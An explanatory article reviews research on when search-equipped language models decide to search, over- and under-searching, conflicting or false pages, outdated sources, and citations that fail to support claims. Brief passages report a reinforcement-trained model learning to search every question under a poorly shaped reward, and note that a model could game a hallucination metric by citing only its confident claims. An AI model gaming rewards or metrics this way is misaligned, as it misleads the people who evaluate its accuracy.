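Searching can also do harm. Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-120B's answers from memory were already highly accurate, searching made 32% of them worse. Among its weaker answers, searching improved 44%. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how a model can drop a correct answer in favour of "insufficient information" when its search finds nothing.

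### Why changed facts defeat the rule

A model has to estimate both chances before it searches, and its confidence in a remembered answer comes from training. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave the name of a former coach, Thomas Tuchel, instead of the correct answer, Luis Enrique.

Suppose a model assigns a 97% probability to Tuchel still being the coach. By that estimate, a search can add at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.6 cents at the prices above, so under the rule the model should not search. But Tuchel has been replaced, so the chance that the remembered answer is right is zero. If a search would find the new coach 95% of the time, it is worth 19 cents. The rule gives the wrong result because the model's estimate is out of date.

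*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tested whether signs of uncertainty reveal outdated facts in six models with up to 9 billion weights. It measured how often a method gave a changed fact a higher warning score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A classifier trained on the models' internal states, using facts labelled as changed or unchanged, reached 0.80–0.93.

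A simple formula that ignores the model altogether also beat the confidence methods, with 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff:

risk = 1 − exp(−ρt)

ρ is how many times a year the fact used to change, and t is the number of years since the model's knowledge cutoff. For a post that changes hands every four years on average, the risk two years after the cutoff is 39%. In a simulation that allowed lookups for only 20% of questions, the trained classifier caught 63% of outdated answers, the formula 49% and the model's uncertainty about its first token 45%.

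### Four ways of deciding

The simplest policy is to search every time. This suits small models, which recall facts poorly. In an example from *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights wrote that it needed to search for the director of *The Great Silence*, but then answered from memory and named Sergio Leone. The director was Sergio Corbucci. However, a model that always searches does so even for easy questions, and searching makes some good answers worse.

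A separate classifier can instead assess each question first. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) describes Adaptive-RAG, which retrieves nothing, retrieves once or retrieves repeatedly, depending on how complex the question seems. In 2024 Google offered developers a score from 0 to 1 for how much a prompt would benefit from search. "Who won the latest F1 grand prix?" scored 0.97, and a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13. At the default threshold of 0.3, a request for a toy for a two-year-old, which scored 0.36, would trigger a search, although Google commented that the model could rely on its own knowledge. Such a classifier can respond to a word like "latest" regardless of the model's confidence in its answer.

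The model's own confidence is a third possible trigger. FLARE, a 2023 method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, works as follows:

1. The model drafts its next sentence.
2. Software checks the probability of each token in the draft.
3. If any token falls below a threshold, the software builds a query from the uncertain draft and searches.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the results.

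In the invented fire story, a trigger based on token probability would start a search for the fire chief's name, because "Daniel" had a probability of only 2%. But a token can also have a low probability because several wordings fit equally well, and a high-probability name like "Tuchel" would not start a search even if it were wrong. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reports that confidence-based triggers averaged less than one search per question and gave better results than constant retrieval, though they fell well short of an ideal trigger.

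Finally, a model can be trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search, but the reward must be well designed. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Search-R1, whose reward depends only on the final answer, learned to search for every question. Its 7-billion-weight model could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward each time the model searched made it skip searches it needed.

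AdaSearch trains a model to answer questions and to decide whether to search in separate stages. In the first stage, the model practises answering both with search and from memory, earning a reward for right answers either way. It then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the label is "yes", meaning that memory is enough, and otherwise "no". In the second stage, the model learns to reason about a question and predict this label. Once trained, it predicts the label before answering and searches only if the prediction is "no".

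| Training of Qwen 2.5 3B | Right answers | Right when it skipped the search |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 38.1% | Almost never skipped |
| Reward reduced for each search | 33.2% | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% |

On this model, AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 but was about 2 points less accurate. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time and money a search takes. More than half of AdaSearch's answers from memory were still wrong, although searching would not have corrected all of them. The labels also reflect what the model knew during training, so a fact that changes later is still labeled "yes". *SAAS* (2026) updates the comparison between searching and not searching throughout training, because the model learns to answer more questions from memory, but the updates stop when training ends.

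### Searching too much

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (January 2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues examined what search does when a question has no answer. Half of their 1,188 test questions are unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some make a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The answerable questions, such as one about how many cubs a tiger has, are similar in wording and length.

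The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes asking for clarification, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the American state. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched a human's on 84 of the 100 that both checked.

To measure cost, the researchers divide the total cost of all questions by the number of correct responses:

tokens per correct answer = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / correct responses

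For each question, the model generates g tokens, reads x tokens and runs s searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A model that generates 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches once has a cost of 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000 tokens. If it does this for two questions and gets one right, its cost is 2,000 tokens per correct answer.

Nine models answered the questions with and without search over a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

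| | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% | 382 → 765 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% | 133 → 462 |
| Average of the other eight | 58.0% → 70.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% | 413 → 803 |

The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% gain in answers and a 12.8% loss in abstention. These are relative figures, equal to changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. One small model accounts for most of the loss in abstention. Abstention fell by only 2.5 points across the other eight, and it rose slightly for Kimi-K2. The doubling in tokens per correct answer is more consistent, with increases for every model.

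Models make some searches they don't need. Xie and colleagues took the correct responses of six models and made each model answer again with fewer of its search results. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have been enough, so they made 70.5% more searches than necessary. The overall accuracy of o4-mini rose from 57.4% with no searches to 60.9% with up to three, and was 60.1% with up to 19.

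Search may make models less likely to abstain because people rarely write pages explaining that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated a problem with the question. The models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated a problem, compared with 16–20% when all of them seemed to support an answer.

The researchers tried four remedies on six of the models, none of which required training:

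| Remedy | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have it first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents explaining why questions are unanswerable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

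On average, the three changes to the prompt raised abstention by 10–13 points, far more than search had lowered it in these six models, and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. Accuracy sometimes fell further. Telling Llama 3.3 70B that it could abstain, for example, cut its accuracy on those questions by 5.5 points. Even with the best remedy, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The added documents helped less, possibly because they ranked too low in the search results.

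### Searching too little

Skipping a search is an error only when the model's memory isn't good enough. A model can name the capital of South Korea without a web page, to use an example from *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025). A low search rate therefore isn't an error by itself, and a test has to establish what the model knows.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about well-known facts and 200 based on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Searching so rarely for well-known facts was good judgement, because both models got at least 99% of those questions right without search.

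Mistral Small ran a search on only 20% of the news questions. It was right on 38 of the 39 it looked up. Of the 152 it didn't look up, it declined to answer 90, got 42 right and got 20 wrong. It usually failed by declining to answer when a search would probably have helped, rather than by answering wrongly. Mistral's instructions were to search only for current or obscure information. Because of a coding mistake, GPT-5 mini never received those instructions, so the comparison between the two isn't quite fair.

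The wording of a question also affected the decision. GPT-5 mini ran a search for 98% of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but for 82% of those without one. For Mistral, the figures were 34% and 2%. A question such as "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" contains no year or word of that kind.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what each model knows. The researchers asked four small open models every TruthfulQA question ten times without tools. They used a strict definition of when a search was necessary, counting any question that the model got wrong even once. When the models had a search tool, they skipped the search on 57–74% of the questions that needed one (16–20% of all questions). They also searched unnecessarily on 13–23% of all questions.

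The models' internal states often indicated that a tool was necessary even when the models didn't call one. Most of the mismatches arose at the step from that signal to the action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a method that reads such a signal and uses it to steer the model's decision. The method cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss in accuracy.

A model can also search about as often as it should, but for the wrong questions. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as it did without search. Searching every time gave 0.86. Choosing the better of the search and no-search results for each item would have given 0.94 while using search for 39% of items. Part of that gap is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and the better of two attempts would score higher even if search made no difference.

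## When the retrieved pages are missing, conflicting or false

A model that correctly decides to search can still give a wrong answer. The search may miss the page the model needs, or it may return pages that disagree with each other, contradict what the model learned in training, or are false.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The right page is missing | A BBC Hindi article puts Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. The search returns English pages that put them at 10–12%. |
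| Pages disagree | A user asks for the valency of mercury in mercury(I) chloride. It is 2, but people often confuse valency with oxidation state, which is 1. |
| The page contradicts the model's memory | The model remembers Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, and a current page names Luis Enrique. |
| The page is false | A fake news site claims that eight million people in Taiwan signed a petition against the president. |

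### Finding the right page for the day's news

Chatbots with web search answer most questions about the day's news correctly, and when they fail, they usually haven't found the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top fifteen articles from each of the BBC's English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers, for a total of 2,100. A typical question asked for a detail such as the host city of the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

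Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

The multiple-choice format makes these scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

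Without search, the models' accuracy on the English questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would score 20%, so the models could still work out many answers from what they already knew about a continuing story.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no page that was relevant enough | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
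| The model found the information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| The model's own reasoning or beliefs overrode the page | 8.2% |
| The model misread a page or mixed up people, dates or qualifiers | 11.1% |

The first two rows account for 71.5% of the errors. The division is rough, because the three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of cases. The search engine and the chatbot can both contribute to these errors, since the chatbot writes the query and chooses which results to use. The models rarely misinterpreted the right page once they had it, which happened in 49 of 12,600 answers.

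The merchant mariners are an example of the second row. A model that answers "10–12%" has reported a real page accurately, and the figure may be right for some other year or definition. The user is unlikely to notice the error because the answer is plausible and cites a real source.

This kind of substitution was especially common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. The models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering the Hindi questions. Suzgun and colleagues ran all their searches from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local news, and the models were less accurate on local news in every language. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet still got nine questions in ten right without ever citing the BBC.

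### Pages that disagree or don't help

The BBC questions had one clear answer that was usually on the web. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduced questions for which a search returns conflicting pages or none with the right answer. Six researchers worked on the questions for eight months, averaging more than an hour per question. Each question had to sound natural, have a single answer and come with a web page supporting that answer.

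The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. The researchers rewrote each question until GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the small versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout had all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search. Seal-Hard adds other difficult questions that at least one of those models sometimes got right, for a total of 254.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
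|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| o3 | – | 14.4% | – | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |

GPT-4.1 scores zero on Seal-0 because the researchers kept only questions that it failed, so the other scores are more informative. With search, GPT-5 gained 26 to 28 points, but DeepSeek-R1 lost half its score on Seal-Hard. The two models searched differently, however. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search and could choose its own queries, while DeepSeek-R1 received only Google results pasted into its prompt.

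More reasoning did not reliably help on Seal-0. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%, and o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can magnify misleading material from the search results. That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because Seal-0 has only 111 questions and o4-mini's right answers fell only from seven to five.

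Models can fail even when they have the page that contains the answer. Given that page and no others, GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of Seal-Hard questions correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. Many of the questions also require the model to filter a table, count entries or notice a false assumption.

Misleading pages make the task harder, particularly for weaker models. Another version of the test mixed the right page with others that looked relevant but didn't help. With the right page placed first, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 misleading pages to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

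People find these questions hard as well. Five researchers who had not written any of the questions tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with Google and up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. On the same 50 questions, o3 scored 28.0%. When the five researchers instead worked from one right page and four misleading ones, their average rose to 50.4%.

Later models have done somewhat better on Seal-0. Kimi K2.5 leads LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard with 57.4%. On Wizwand's leaderboard, *Complex information-seeking on Seal-0*, the top score in May 2026 was 56.2%, by Argus, a system that runs several search agents in parallel. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 50% there and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.5%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026. The systems also used different search tools, and models may by now have seen the questions, which are public.

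### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Researchers study conflicts between a page and a model's memory by planting altered passages. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model questions without any documents, and note the answers it gives from memory.
2. Take a passage that supports each answer and replace the answer with another of the same type. For example, a passage that places the Space Needle in Seattle now places it in Portland.
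3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. Count the answers that match the model's memory (m) and those that match the passage (c), and leave out the rest.

The share of conflicts that memory wins is then

m / (m + c)

Suppose that a model answers 200 such questions, and 30 answers match its memory, 150 match the passage and 20 match neither. Leaving out the last 20, the model followed its memory in 30 of 180 cases, or 17%. Whether that rate is good depends on whether the passages are correct. A model that answers "Portland" because the passage says so is grounded but wrong, while following the passage would correct an outdated answer about a football coach.

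Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results on whether models follow their memory or a document that contradicts it. According to a review by Pham and colleagues, some found that models tend to favour memory. One pattern was that models relied on memory for common knowledge and on documents for obscure facts. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), by contrast, found that models were very receptive to a contradicting passage if it was coherent and convincing. Models also seem to judge a passage more by how relevant it looks than by signs of credibility, such as scientific references.

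Ordinary search results can also make a model answer wrongly when it would have been right from memory. On the Seal-Hard questions whose answers date from before 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.6% from memory and 14.8% with search results in the prompt. On questions about 2025, whose answers it could not have learned in training, search raised its score from 0% to 5.4%.

The opposite error, in which the model disregards the retrieved page, occurred in about 1% of all answers in the BBC test. Gemini 3 Pro was the most prone to it. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 21.2% of that model's errors to overriding retrieved information, compared with 6–10% for the other models.

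A model that appears to favor an outdated fact over a retrieved page may not have opened the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested open models on about 50 sports claims that had gone out of date. When Gemma 4 31B had to pick out the relevant Wikipedia page from a list of search results, it endorsed the old claim in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. With the same page already in its prompt, it never endorsed the old claim. The same change reduced GPT-OSS-20B's errors from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50. The smaller Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors in 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16, so what a model learned in training does sometimes override the page.

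### Outdated pages

If models usually follow the text they receive, an old page can undo what a model has learned since. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found signs of this in October 2025. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that comes with a supporting passage for each question. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. For each model they calculated

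gap = share of answers matching current facts − share matching the 2019 answers

A positive gap means that the model's answers are closer to the present than to 2019. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 2.67 percentage points without the passages and −12.22 with them, a shift of almost 15 points towards the old answers. The other models moved in the same direction.

The true effect is probably smaller. Jiang and colleagues counted 63.78% of these BoolQ answers as out of date, which is hard to believe, since even random yes-or-no answers would differ only half the time. Some of their "current" answers must be wrong or have failed to match for other reasons. In those cases, a model that read the passage correctly would still appear to have reverted to the 2019 answer. The eight models were also mostly small, and all dated from 2023 or 2024.

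A retrieved page from early 2023 might name China as the world's most populous country. A model that learned in training that India has since overtaken China could answer correctly from memory but wrongly after reading the page. Developers of search systems can reduce this risk by showing the model each page's date, although models don't use dates reliably.

### False pages and propaganda

Some pages are false from the start, and some of their publishers hope chatbots will use them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported a test of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots repeated claims from a large pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. In a more recent case, NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked about a petition in Taiwan, had cited a fake site's story that it had eight million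 signatures.

A newer test had a more encouraging result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. They chose 15 false stories spread since December 2025 by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. One leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", though Russia had shelled it. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

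On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR checked the main point of each answer but not every sentence.

NPR also compared the chatbots with the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the chatbots failed less often. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed only if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically. Both standards are lenient. A search engine that returned one accurate link and nine false ones would pass, even if the user clicked on a false one.

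The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's usually did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links.

Some chatbot answers included a correction where few readers would see it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

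State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, so poor sources may have contributed to the failures. This doesn't prove that the sites caused them, because a story with few reliable reports is harder to debunk and also leaves more room for such sites in the search results.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reached a more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. For five months from February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about viral claims shortly before publishing their own fact checks and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. A Gemini model invented a history of King Charles intervening in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

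Full Fact's second test, in October, used everyday questions instead of viral claims. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate on the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

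### Why the tests seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results were presented. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. The chatbots NPR tested failed to debunk about a quarter of the false stories. The two tests used different claims, chatbots and scoring rules, but their figures are much closer than the headlines. Full Fact's 39 errors can't be converted into a rate because Full Fact didn't publish how many answers it checked.

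The kind of claim also matters. In tests run before its fact checks were published, Full Fact recorded 33 errors, 27 of them about a picture or video. The prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image files, and OpenAI argued that this affected the results. Full Fact also used the interface for software developers. Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. NPR, by contrast, asked about stories in words and used the public chatbots.

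The largest difference is probably whether anyone had already published a correction. Full Fact first asked its questions before it had published its own correction. After it published one, the chatbots often changed their answers and cited it, and Full Fact lists only five errors that persisted. Grok also made a new error when it corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York. The false stories in NPR's test had been circulating for up to seven months, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one.

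An experiment in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this explanation. The researchers gave models claims to judge, along with summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of how well the models' verdicts matched the correct ones, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since a summary of a fact check normally includes the verdict.

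Chatbots do much worse when a question contains a false detail and no page corrects it. Suzgun and colleagues based questions on real BBC stories and changed one detail in each. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025 the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's 53% figure came from a different organisation, so the correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

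| Model | Right answer | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models had scored 88–96% on unaltered questions from those days. There were only 100 altered questions per model, all in English and designed to mislead, so the table doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The table also makes Claude look worse than it was, because Claude often pointed out the false detail before choosing the wrong option, and a user who read that warning would at least know to check the question.

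## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A model can link to a good page for a claim that the page doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues give an example from HalluHard, their February 2026 test. A model wrote that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced the set. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but the paper's rules exclude answers that change over time.

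A citation therefore raises three separate questions:

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look for it and compare the title, author and date | A link that leads to an error page |
| Does it support the claim? | Read it | The SimpleQA paper, cited for time-sensitive questions |
| Is it right? | Compare it with other evidence | A passage containing the claim that water has a smell |

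LaMDA's citation accuracy measured only whether a reply came with a web address, which answers none of these questions.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They named it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement s passes for a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence

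"According to P, s"

The reader first has to understand the statement in its context. For example, the reader can't judge LaMDA's reply "He is 35 years old right now" without knowing that "he" is Rafael Nadal and when the conversation took place. The source also has to support the whole statement. By design, AIS doesn't measure whether the source is right. Gao and colleagues used AIS to compare RARR with LaMDA's research step.

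Few readers check cited sources themselves. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported claims, so automatic checkers take it apart first. Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, describe a typical system with four steps:

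1. A language model splits the answer into single claims that make sense without the rest of the text.
2. The model writes two search queries for each claim. A second query reduces the risk of finding only pages that agree with it.
3. Software sends the queries to five search engines and collects the short snippets they return.
4. The model compares each claim with its snippets and labels it factual or not factual, with an explanation and links. The answer's score is the share of claims that it labels factual.

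In their example, someone asks whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and is told that Jupiter is less dense, with densities given as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. FactSearch extracts five claims from this answer and accepts three, for a score of 60%. It rejects the claim that Jupiter is less dense, which the answer's own figures contradict.

Fang and Mackenzie tested the system on 50 answers with known labels. Using GPT-5.2, it labelled 92.7% of the claims correctly but only 82% of the whole answers, because an answer counts as factual only if all its claims do. FacTool, a similar system from 2023, labelled 84.1% of the claims correctly, and models that checked answers without searching scored 77–80%. About 76% of the claims were true, judging by the scores for FacTool and the models without search, so a checker that accepted every claim would have done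 almost as well as those models.

FactSearch tends to reject a claim when Wikipedia, news sites and academic databases conflict. Fang and Mackenzie consider rejecting a true claim safer than accepting a false one, because a person can recheck a claim the system flagged, but nobody will recheck one it accepted.

### Snippets and full documents

The best-known checker of this kind is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from the Google DeepMind paper *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE searches Google five times for each claim, and each query can build on the earlier results. A language model then decides whether the results support the claim. Like FactSearch, SAFE reads only the search snippets, not the full pages.

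A checker that relies on snippets can reject a claim that the full source supports. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited a review of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, to support a claim about their effect on a rare kind of particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only a general review of the subject. The review does discuss the effect, but in a part the snippets left out.

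A checker that reads only a snippet of the source can also make the opposite error and accept a claim that the source does not support. Suppose the claim is "The drug halves the risk of a stroke", and the snippet reads "… the drug halves the risk of a stroke …". The full sentence might be "A larger trial did not confirm that the drug halves the risk of a stroke."

HalluHard's judge, a set of programs built around the language model GPT-5 mini, opens the documents. It searches up to five times per claim, stopping early if it has enough evidence. In each round, it can fetch about two web pages and one PDF. It then cuts the text into blocks and keeps roughly 1,500 words from the blocks closest to the claim. If it still can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a model that can run its own searches. Although the judge can access full documents, it bases its verdict on selected passages, so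 it could miss a qualification elsewhere in a long paper.

The original SAFE checks whether anything in the search results supports a claim, so a true claim with the wrong reference can pass. HalluHard's judge instead has to find the cited source and check the claim against it.

To compare the judges, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to label the claims in ten answers to research questions. The students labeled more than 120 claims in about ten hours.

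| Agreement | On whether the reference is correct | On whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web search judge and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed with the students on support more often than SAFE did, but the 6-point gap is only about seven claims. Half of the cases that HalluHard's judge got right and SAFE got wrong were due to missing context, and the other half were due to differences in how strictly the judges read the wording. Opening full documents is sensible, but this experiment adds only a little evidence for it.

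### What HalluHard asks

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had mentioned plans to visit his mother in a distant city. A medical one is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30.

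After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another, so each conversation has three answers. The first model is instructed to cite a source next to every factual claim.

For the legal, research and medical questions, the hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked

A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong or doesn't fully support it. "Hallucination" here therefore means a failure of grounding, and some hallucinated claims may be true. Claims without a citation aren't counted, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by citing sources only for its high-confidence claims.

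Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looks for things that don't exist, such as an invented software package or a call to "pandas.read_jsonl", a function the pandas library doesn't have. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one of these.

Fan and colleagues used all 200 programming questions. To save money, they ran 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the other three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

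| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
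| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The strongest system, Opus with search, hallucinated at a rate of about 30%, compared with 60% for the same model without search. Both figures average the percentage of individual claims that were hallucinated with the percentage of whole programming answers that were. In the three fields with citations, search lowered Opus's rate from about 71% to about 31%, a larger drop than in the overall average.

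Search cut the rates on research and medical questions for both models. With search, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Those two changes are small enough to be chance, but they give no evidence that search helped in those cases.

Fan and colleagues tested only these two models with search. They left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. All the models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe the systems of late 2026.

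### Invented references and unsupported content

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but did not fully support them.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, claim unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
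| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references, probably because models can copy a title from a search result instead of making one up. Search reduced unsupported claims much less. With search, 46% of GPT-5.2's claims still had a correct reference that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. Among claims with correct references, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

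Search may therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice. A reader can catch an invented paper by trying to look it up, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't make the claim.

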